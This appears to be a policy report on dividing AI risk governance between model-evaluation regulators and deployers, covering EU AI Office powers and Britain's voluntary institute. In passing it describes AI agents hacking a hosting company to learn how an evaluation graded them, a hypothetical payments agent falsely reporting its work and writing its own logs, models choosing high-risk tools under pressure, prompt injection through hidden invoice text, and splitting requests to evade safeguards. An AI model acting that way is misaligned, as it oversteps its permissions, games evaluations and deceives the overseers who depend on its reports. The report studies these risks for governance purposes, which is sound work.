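# Which AI risks a model-evaluation regulator can govern and which deployers must control

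## The parties, the technology and the difference between hazard and risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually passes through at least two organisations before it affects anyone. One company trains a model and releases it, and another connects the model to its own data and tools and uses it. A government that wants to prevent harm can give a public body the legal power to obtain models and test them before or around their release (an evaluation authority), or it can place duties on the organisations that use them. The authority can examine the model but sees little of what happens to it afterwards, while the organisation using it knows the task, the data and the people involved but little about how the model came to behave as it does. Deciding which of them should handle which risks requires terms that people in the field use loosely.

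### One model in three places

In an invented example, a developer (the organisation that trains a model and releases it) has three customers who all run the same model. A hospital wants to sort referral letters from family doctors by urgency. A bank wants a payments agent that matches invoices to orders and sends the money. A software firm wants a coding agent that edits its programs, runs the tests and installs packages written by outsiders. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human direction.

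They share only the trained network. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found the boundary between model and system ambiguous and proposed a boundary that a non-specialist could apply. They define a model as a set of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture needed to run them. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts.

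By that test, the hospital's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the database of clinic rules that the software looks up are part of the system. But if the bank trains a small add-on, a few extra parameters fitted to its own invoices and attached to the original network, the add-on counts as part of the model. The bank is then no longer running exactly the model that was tested before release. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are harder to classify, because some consist of trained parameters and others are plain lists of rules; Sun and colleagues leave them at "maybe". Agents are systems because they have memory and tools. EU lawmakers drew a similar line. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

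Companies often use "model" more loosely, to mean the whole bundle of network, filters and default instructions that they sell. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. A report that a model was tested can therefore refer to the network or the bundle, and the difference can affect who is liable. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues also discuss, a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because parts of the system they had built around the model had elicited the material.

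A deployment is one system in use by one organisation for one purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the deployment environment as the use case together with the technical and institutional context. The institutional context matters because two hospitals could buy identical referral software and still have different deployments, if a consultant at one reads every letter the software ranks as routine and nobody at the other does.

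### Developers, deployers, users and affected persons

The hospital, the bank and the software firm are deployers. The AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act calls the developer the "provider" of the model. Some writers use "developer" more broadly; Bengio and colleagues apply it to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems.

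There may be another company between the developer and the deployer. If the hospital buys its referral tool from a vendor that built it on the developer's model, the vendor is a "downstream provider" under the Act. If the software firm assembles its coding agent in-house and puts it into service under its own name, the firm can be both the system's provider and its deployer. Distinguishing the developer from the deployer is enough for most purposes below, but the vendor matters in determining who chose a particular setting.

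Users are the people who work with the system, such as the booking clerk at the hospital, the accounts staff at the bank and the programmer. Affected persons are those for whom its output has consequences, and they may never use the system or know that it exists. They include a patient whose letter is put in the wrong queue, a supplier whose payment goes astray, and a stranger running a program that the coding agent has damaged.

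The legal texts are a poor guide to the terms "affected persons" and "user". The final AI Act uses "affected persons" without defining it, although Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, included a definition. The Commission's original proposal, in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, used "the user" where the final list of parties has "deployer". Commentary from the drafting years may therefore call the hospital the user, while a reader today would take "user" to mean the clerk.

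The term "operator" is even more confusing. Article 3 applies it to every party in the supply chain: providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a collective term lets lawmakers write common provisions for everyone and still vary the obligations by role. A sentence about operators' duties under the Act may therefore refer to the company that trained the model. In this report, "operator-side" always means the deployer's side, and an operator-side control is a measure that the deployer sets and runs.

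### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability. Risk is the chance and size of harm from a hazard in given circumstances. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This closely matches the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as the root of many international product-safety standards. That paper also discusses a more demanding definition, from Kaplan and Garrick in 1981, in which a risk consists of a scenario describing what can happen, its likelihood, and its consequences. The scenario is the useful addition because specifying it requires stating what the system is doing at the time and who is nearby.

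Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a worked example for a language model. The hazard is that the model generates text encoding bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. The risk is that hazard's severity, rated "critical" (discriminatory or other harm that may injure several people), and its likelihood, rated "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten). Khlaaf offers this as an informal illustration, and both ratings would have to differ between the two systems in the running example, even though the hazard is the same. Biased text in the hospital's system could push a group of patients down a queue, while in the coding agent it might appear in a comment that no customer reads.

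*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it may have to work close to frail people whose movements are hard to predict, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mostly endangers the workers who service it, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work on it.

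Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly than AI researchers do. For McDermid and colleagues, a hazard is a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. They would class the dangerous capabilities on developers' lists, such as automating cyberattacks, as "particular risks" rather than hazards. Engineers use that label for failures with very wide consequences, such as an aircraft engine bursting its casing. AI researchers' broader sense of "hazard" is more convenient for discussing model testing, because capabilities are a large part of what testers look for. It is disputed whether a tester who finds a dangerous capability has learned anything about safety.

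### How a hazard becomes a harm

A hazard does harm only when a person or an asset is exposed to it and the safeguards against it fail. One hazard is that language models sometimes act on instructions that a stranger has planted in the text they process. For example, a fraudster might add a line to an invoice, in type too small for a person to notice, giving a new account number for the supplier.

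Suppose a system processes N documents in a month. A share e of them carry a planted instruction, the system acts on a share h of those instructions, and the deployer's own checks miss a share b of those actions. The expected number of harmful events in a month is then N × e × h × b. Suppose also that an evaluation authority has tested the model and found that h is 1%. The other figures in the table are also invented, but the rows differ in plausible ways.

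| Deployment | Documents per month (N) | Planted instructions (N × e) | Acted on, at h = 1% | Missed by the deployer's checks (b) | Harmful events per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 100% (no check) | 0.0005 |
| Bank | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Software firm | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |

The hospital receives letters from doctors it knows, and even with no check it would have less than one event per century. The bank, where a second employee approves each payment, would have one about every four years. Without that approval, it would have one every five months, with the same model and the same test result. The software firm's coding agent reads far more text from strangers, and the firm keeps the rate down to one event every ten months only by running the agent in a sealed environment without passwords. These rates don't measure how severe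 an event is. A bank can sometimes recover a payment, while a misplaced referral can delay a cancer diagnosis.

The multiplication is also valid only if b is the miss rate for cases in which the model has already gone wrong. If the bank replaced its human approver with a second copy of the same model, the copy might well be fooled by the same invoice, and b could approach 100%. Engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues warn that even two "different" models will probably share limitations if trained on the same data.

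A model tester can measure only one of the four quantities, h, and only under test conditions. The hospital's system prompt or the bank's add-on may change it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Testers can narrow the gap by building mock deployments. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, want developers to consider, before release, the tools that later systems can foreseeably give a model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, applies to models, not systems, but signatories accept that their assessments should include the foreseeable system architecture and surrounding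 software. They also report their assumptions about how others will use and integrate the model, under the same code of practice (2025), and update the report if a material change in use undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.

All of that is limited to what somebody can foresee. A tester can guess that some bank will connect the model to a payment system. Only the bank can find out, from its own logs, that its approver clears forty payments in ten minutes on a Friday afternoon, or how many hostile invoices arrive. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds two things a deployer is well placed to know: how much weight the system's output carries against other evidence, and whether anyone would detect an error before it did damage. At the hospital, both depend on whether the consultant reads the letter or just the ranking.

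The deployer misses other things, because it sees only the outputs its own work produces. A behaviour that appears once in a million runs, or only in circumstances the bank never creates, will not show up in the bank's logs. None of the three customers would have a reason to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Evaluations and operator-side controls

Model evaluations come in three kinds. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For instance, on one virology test in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored 40.7%, while human experts scored 22.0%. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *PropensityBench* (2025) offered models simulated dangerous tools and found that under pressure, such as scarce resources,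 they frequently picked the high-risk ones. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections hold when testers try to get round them, for example by rephrasing a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Bengio and colleagues report that these methods still sometimes work.

Operator-side controls act on exposure and on the last barrier, and most leave the model unchanged. The deployer can limit permissions (a ceiling on each payment, no access to passwords), require a person to approve actions in advance, keep logs, and maintain a way to stop the system. The law already requires some deployers to take some of these measures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that, other things being equal, restricting what a system can reach and do will probably reduce both the chance of losing control of it and the severity and persistence of any resulting harm. Barrett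 and colleagues' measures for stopping a system include people with assigned responsibility as well as a mechanism to override or deactivate it, so a bank whose agent pays invoices overnight would have to consider this when scheduling staff. A deployer can also decline to deploy a system. The *Playbook* would rule out giving a system direct control of nuclear weapons, for example, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

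## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

An evaluation authority can identify a hazard by finding a dangerous capability in a model, but some researchers think the authority learns very little about safety from this. The best-known version of this view is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They disputed the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They thought this assumption was so widespread that hardly anyone stated it, and that policymakers relied on it when they looked for a threshold of training computation above which a model becomes risky enough to regulate.

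### The argument from missing context

The argument assumes that whether an output does harm depends on context. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, may warn an employee about a deadline and ask them to click a link. An honest colleague might send the same words, because the fraud is in the web page that the link opens.

The next premise is that the model often lacks this context. It writes the email without receiving the page, just as it answers an essay question without being told whether it is a student's homework.

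An adversary can also withhold the context on purpose. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help a disinformation campaign, because its organizers could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point again in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker can ask a model, in separate requests, to scan social media profiles, pick targets and write personal messages. The plan that combines these requests into an attack exists only in the attacker's own code.

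They conclude that developers cannot make AI safe by working on the model alone. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Telling the model more about its users might help, but the 2025 essay warns that this would give thieves more personal data to steal and would break a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have no more access than its task requires.

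People who wanted governments to regulate developers had already accepted much of this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) granted that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see during development. The two camps disagreed about what to do next.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Text that reproduces copyrighted works from memory is a similar case. Their essay is mainly about misuse, but they think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to accidents, bias and planted instructions. They accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice.

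They make four recommendations. Defences against misuse should sit mainly where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. Anyone assessing a release should count only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, since any model can be misused. Third parties should lead red teaming, because a developer that found its model could run a cyberattack, and could not prevent it, would have to admit to releasing it anyway.

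### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, answered the essay in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made several important points and some mistaken ones. In his view, some safety measures work best when applied to the model and others when applied to the system or its surroundings, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful.

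O'Keefe can accept that harm depends on context, that models often lack the context, and that adversaries can hide it. His argument is also consistent with the conclusion, which concerns model-level work *alone*. He denies the unstated premise needed to extend that conclusion to a general case against working on models, namely that a measure is not worth taking if it cannot tell good uses from bad ones.

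That premise is false, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that a share p of requests of some kind come from people who mean harm, and that refusing stops a share s of those people. Each one stopped avoids harm worth H, and each honest request refused costs B. Refusing every request of that kind does more good than harm when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in 10,000 requests to write an email is fraudulent. Refusing all of them would stop half the fraudsters, save an average of $20 per stopped email, and waste 50 cents' worth of each honest user's time. Refusal would then save a tenth of a cent per request and cost about 50 cents. For sexual images of children, practically no request is legitimate, so the cost of refusal to honest users is close to zero.

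Narayanan and Kapoor reason in the same way in a footnote. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still called a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off. So they too accept that a measure that ignores context can be worth having, and they disagree with O'Keefe mostly about how often it is. That depends on p, s, H and B, which are facts about people and their circumstances as much as about models.

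### Defining, assuring and improving safety

People in this debate disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that safety cannot be *defined* at the model level, that it cannot be *assured* there, and that it cannot be *improved* there.

The easiest claim to defend is that safety, by definition, belongs to a system in use and not to a model alone. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, says, "Software by itself cannot be unsafe, and neither can machine-learned models." Harm starts when software moves something or when somebody acts on its output. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reaches the same conclusion from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on society's current values, which no measurement of a model can supply. On this reading, the safety frameworks that AI companies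 publish are closer to security, because they enforce boundaries that the developer itself set around the model. Safety scientists call safety an emergent property, one that is much easier to describe for a whole system than for its parts, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) maintains this view even when one very large model does most of the system's work.

This argument is partly about vocabulary. A regulator that accepted all of it could still test models for capabilities and tendencies, and call its findings hazards.

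Assuring safety means giving good evidence that a risk is acceptable. If safety is a property of a deployment, evidence about the model can't be enough, even without the evaluation gap, which *Safe for Whom?* (2025) also describes. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) go further in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, where they consider hard guarantees from the technology practically impossible and want rules on its use instead. But a bank can't give a hard guarantee about its payment approver either, so the lack of guarantees doesn't favour either side.

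Evidence about a model can assure safety against a particular harm in every deployment only by showing that the model could not contribute to that harm in any realistic setting. Developers call this an inability argument. If it holds, nobody needs to know the setting, but it becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

Only the claim that nobody can improve safety at the model level would leave an evaluation authority without a purpose, and it has the least support. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) has a section headed "Why Model-Level Safety Will Always Fail", but the reasons it gives, such as missing logs and the lack of any way to override a system, show only that model-level work is insufficient. It also cites biased hiring systems as failures of deployment. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) uses a similar example, a tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended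 women's colleges, and attributes the harm to bias inherited from past hiring decisions and to deployment without meaningful oversight. Oversight might have caught the problem, but the bias is a defect in the tool itself, which its developer could find and correct.

The same point follows from the earlier formula for harmful events, N × e × h × b. Halving h, the rate at which the model acts on planted instructions, halves the number of events at the bank, the hospital and the software firm, provided that none of them relaxes its own checks in response. Singhal warns that a flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. A correction to the model can reach just as many deployments, which is a strong reason to make it there.

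### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, describe two safety traditions that developed separately. *Downstream* safety is conventional safety engineering, which dates from about 1950 and assesses a product in its context of use. Engineers start from a hazard and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, or start from a faulty component and work forward to its effects. They design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard. *Upstream* safety is the work AI developers do on general-purpose models before anyone has chosen an application. The developers measure what the model can do and have experts attack it, then adjust it and test it again.

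Engineers have some experience of assessing a part without knowing where it will be used. The car industry calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the York authors advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle and both front wheels, or only to the rear wheels. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one specific car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

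McDermid and colleagues think that developers could, like engineers, build in several protections and check whether one cause could defeat them all. Developers might also learn from engineers' targets. Unsafe failures in conventional systems may have to be rarer than one in a million operations or hours, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. Whether that gap is alarming depends on what the model is doing. McDermid and colleagues also like the idea of a contest in which the developer presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and a red team presents a "risk case" against it.

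Engineers also need to know how general-purpose models go wrong. One proposal is for upstream testers to describe broad classes of deviation, which downstream engineers would turn into questions about a particular system. One class is distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training. If a self-driving car were taken from France to Germany, engineers would ask which road signs differ and whether the shared ones are the same size, since size affects how far away a camera can detect them. If testers found that the bank's model sometimes follows planted instructions, engineers would ask which invoice fields a stranger can write in and what payment could result.

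The authors call this speculative, and they have not shown it working on a large model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the same group, takes a whole-system approach that covers both narrow AI and general-purpose models. In the version McDermid and colleagues sketch, test results for a general-purpose model form one module of the safety argument for the system that uses it.

### Three hard cases

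The claims about definition and assurance hold completely for persuasive emails. Nothing in the text of such an email distinguishes marketing from fraud, so no test of the model could show that its emails will be harmless. The figures above suggest that making the model itself safer would require absurd sacrifices.

This doesn't mean the deployer should be in charge, because when the sender is a fraudster, the fraudster is the deployer. The parties who can help are the company hosting the model, the firms that run email services and browsers, and the recipient's employer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a host can examine hundreds of queries from one account after the fact, which reveals much more than a single request does. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying some of the missing context by controlling who gets access. Both measures apply to the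 service around the model, so neither is available once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor treated detailed help with a biological weapon much like the email. They argued that the information was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering to be sure of not contributing to a weapon. This argument is persuasive for a general question about growing cells, but weaker for a request for complete instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Few people have a legitimate need for such instructions, and the request itself contains most of the information needed to judge it. The potential harm is also enormous, so refusing could be justified even if very few of the people asking meant harm and a refusal stopped only some of those who did.

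The factual premise has also become dated. An open-weight model has since outscored human experts on a virology test, although scoring well on a test is not the same as producing a working weapon. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may lower some barriers to information, but stress that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how. They would focus on screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking access to dangerous materials.

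So safety can be improved at the model level here, but it is harder to assure. An attacker can split the project into innocent-looking questions. Removing the knowledge after training is also difficult. *Access Controls* reports that capabilities are hard to define, trace to particular data and remove without side effects, and that many methods only mask them. The risk also still depends on who has a laboratory. The hospital, the bank and the software firm can do almost nothing about this, because the attacker need not be their customer or employee.

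A model may tend to deceive whoever deploys it. For example, the bank's payments agent might report that it matched an invoice to an order when it had not. The bank has plenty of context but lacks a true account of what the agent did, and if the agent also writes the log, the bank's check may fail exactly when the bank needs it. An argument about strangers who hide their purposes from a model has little bearing on this case.

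The amount of harm still depends on the deployment, since an agent that can only draft payments does less damage than one that can send them. But testers can define a tendency that appears across deployments, and developers can try to reduce it. *AI as Normal Technology* likewise treats deception as an engineering problem for developers to address during development and throughout deployment, although it expects the main defences against misaligned models to lie downstream.

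Assurance complicates the case. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that such harm would require both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that tests showed the model did not have both. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind had also limited the claim to "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

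The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both are imperfect analogies for a scheming model, since they were accidents and the Knight loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change with privileged access can do enormous damage. So even a claim about what a model cannot do needed a description of the system, its surroundings and the harm in question.

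### What the argument settles

No test of a model can replace a decision about a deployment. Someone who knows the task, the permissions and the people exposed has to make that decision. A regulator that declared a model "safe" would be claiming knowledge it could not have.

Under this argument, deployers are not responsible for every risk that arises outside the model. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so duties that applied only to its customers would not have covered this test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) present their response to the incident as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which largely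 saw it as a crisis for alignment.

An evaluation authority would still have work to do under this argument. A public body could provide the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want from independent red teaming, and in their 2026 essay on government intervention they accept that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. McDermid and colleagues would have national AI regulators focus on risks that cross sectors, such as every transport booking system failing in the same way at the same time. These regulators would also advise industry regulators, which lack both the legal powers and the capacity to look beyond their own fields.

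Evidence should decide where to intervene against a given risk. *AI Safety* (2026) assigns each failure to the model or the surrounding system according to its primary locus, without treating that as the only cause, which seems a sensible approach. Useful evidence would include how many malicious users a refusal stops, how much it hinders honest ones, and how well hosts detect misuse. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found no reliable evidence on detection, because developers disclosed so little. It also matters whether the downstream defences exist, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have a poor record of paying for them. In the product N × e × h × b, lowering h prevents the most harm where b is high, which is where the later checks are weakest.

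## What a statutory model-evaluation authority may do

Developers are responsible for lowering h, but some will lower it less than the public would want. An evaluation authority can press them only as far as its legal powers allow. The six that matter are the powers to demand information about a model, get access to it, test it, order the developer to correct a fault, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. An authority that can test but not give orders may find a serious hazard and then have to persuade the developer to act. Without the power to test, it has to rely on what the developer chooses to report, even if it can give orders.

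Other organisations do part of this work. A research institute studies models and advises the government, using whatever access developers grant it. A private auditor gets access through an agreement with the developer, which may also limit what the auditor can publish. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, raised the redactions with the Prime Minister and transcribed the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A public authority might well keep the same evidence confidential, but unlike METR, it could order the company to make changes because of it.

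A sector regulator has powers over the companies that use a model, but usually not over the company that trained it. A financial supervisor, for example, can inspect a bank and ask why nobody noticed a misdirected payment. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI, but no single body co-ordinates them.

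### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest body to a full evaluation authority in Europe and the United States. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

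The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", roughly meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

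A company that retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of the resulting model. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. The bank's small add-on would take orders of magnitude less than that, so the bank would not become a model provider. The Office's powers over model providers would not apply to the bank, even if the add-on had raised h.

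Suppose the Office suspects that a model substantially helps criminals break into hospital networks. It would probably begin with Article 91, which allows it to request the documentation that the Act already requires the developer to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

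Under Article 92, the Office can then evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can do so only if the documents were not enough to assess compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

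Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to meet its legal obligations. If the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments of its own during discussions with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

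Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

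A developer does not need the Office's consent to release a model. The Office does not routinely test every model, and it needs a reason to open an evaluation. Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but a developer might dispute that because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that Article 92 does not cover a model it is still testing internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

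Under Article 75, the Office also supervises an AI system when the same company developed both the system and its underlying model. If the developer sold its own payments agent, the Office could examine the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, but a national authority would supervise an agent that the bank built around the developer's model. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the Office to obtain that information.

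The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, left Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 unchanged but rewrote Article 75. The Commission wanted the Office to be the only supervisor of systems whose developer also made the model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted national authorities to keep supervising some fields, including law enforcement, border control and financial institutions.

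Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in their dealings with the Office, and found its approach very cooperative before August. The requests suggested that the Office now expected companies to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, written the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. Although the document was titled "Simple request for information", a developer can be fined solely for ignoring such a request.

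The Office began with paperwork, and its capacity for testing is harder to judge. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Some work on research funding and innovation policy, which leaves far fewer than 125 people to test models. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. It can also hire outside experts under Article 92, but developers compete for the same experts.

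### Britain's voluntary institute

Britain has the reverse arrangement, with an experienced testing body that cannot compel companies to submit to testing. The government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI says on its website that it researches what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

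In autumn 2026 that goodwill turned out to depend partly on the US government. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that the firms were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

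Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and an 11 October report in the Telegraph that credited lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The real gap may have been longer. Kelly reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model earlier in September, and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Butcher also writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Kelly says it asked them. The effect on the institute was the same, because it had no legal claim of its own to set against either an order or a request.

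The following month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Half of them concern what the state can find out. The state has no statutory power to access models, and nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before a release or report incidents afterwards, and employees who reveal problems have too little protection.

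Three more gaps concern what the state can do with such knowledge. It cannot restrict or halt a deployment, and it has insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. The last two gaps are inadequate routes to compensation for people who suffer harm and the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Parliament would have to settle those definitions early, because a regulator with the power to stop a model but no threshold for doing so would have to invent one each time, under pressure from the developer's lawyers.

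The committee's reasoning also points towards a regulator separate from AISI. The committee calls AISI's work invaluable but adds that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn of an incident, or that anything will happen when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, to decide what risk is acceptable. This argument is sound, for the reason Singhal gave about tolerable risk, although a committee of elected politicians might be expected to favour giving such decisions to elected politicians.

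### A clause on critical suppliers, and the case against compulsory testing

In October 2026 the British government added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and apply sanctions if they refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer was abroad.

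Smith opposes the clause, mainly because it is so broad and because the government introduced it so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. Both complaints seem fair, but the British clause is interesting because it would cover a model if a deployer relied on it for something important. The AI Act instead identifies models by their general abilities and the computation used to train them. Under the British clause, a modest model could qualify if it controlled part of the electricity grid.

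The Bill was not yet law at the end of November, when *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promised that the government would pass it. The announcement also called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage their risks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the AI companies. For the time being, the arrangement remained voluntary, and he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation.

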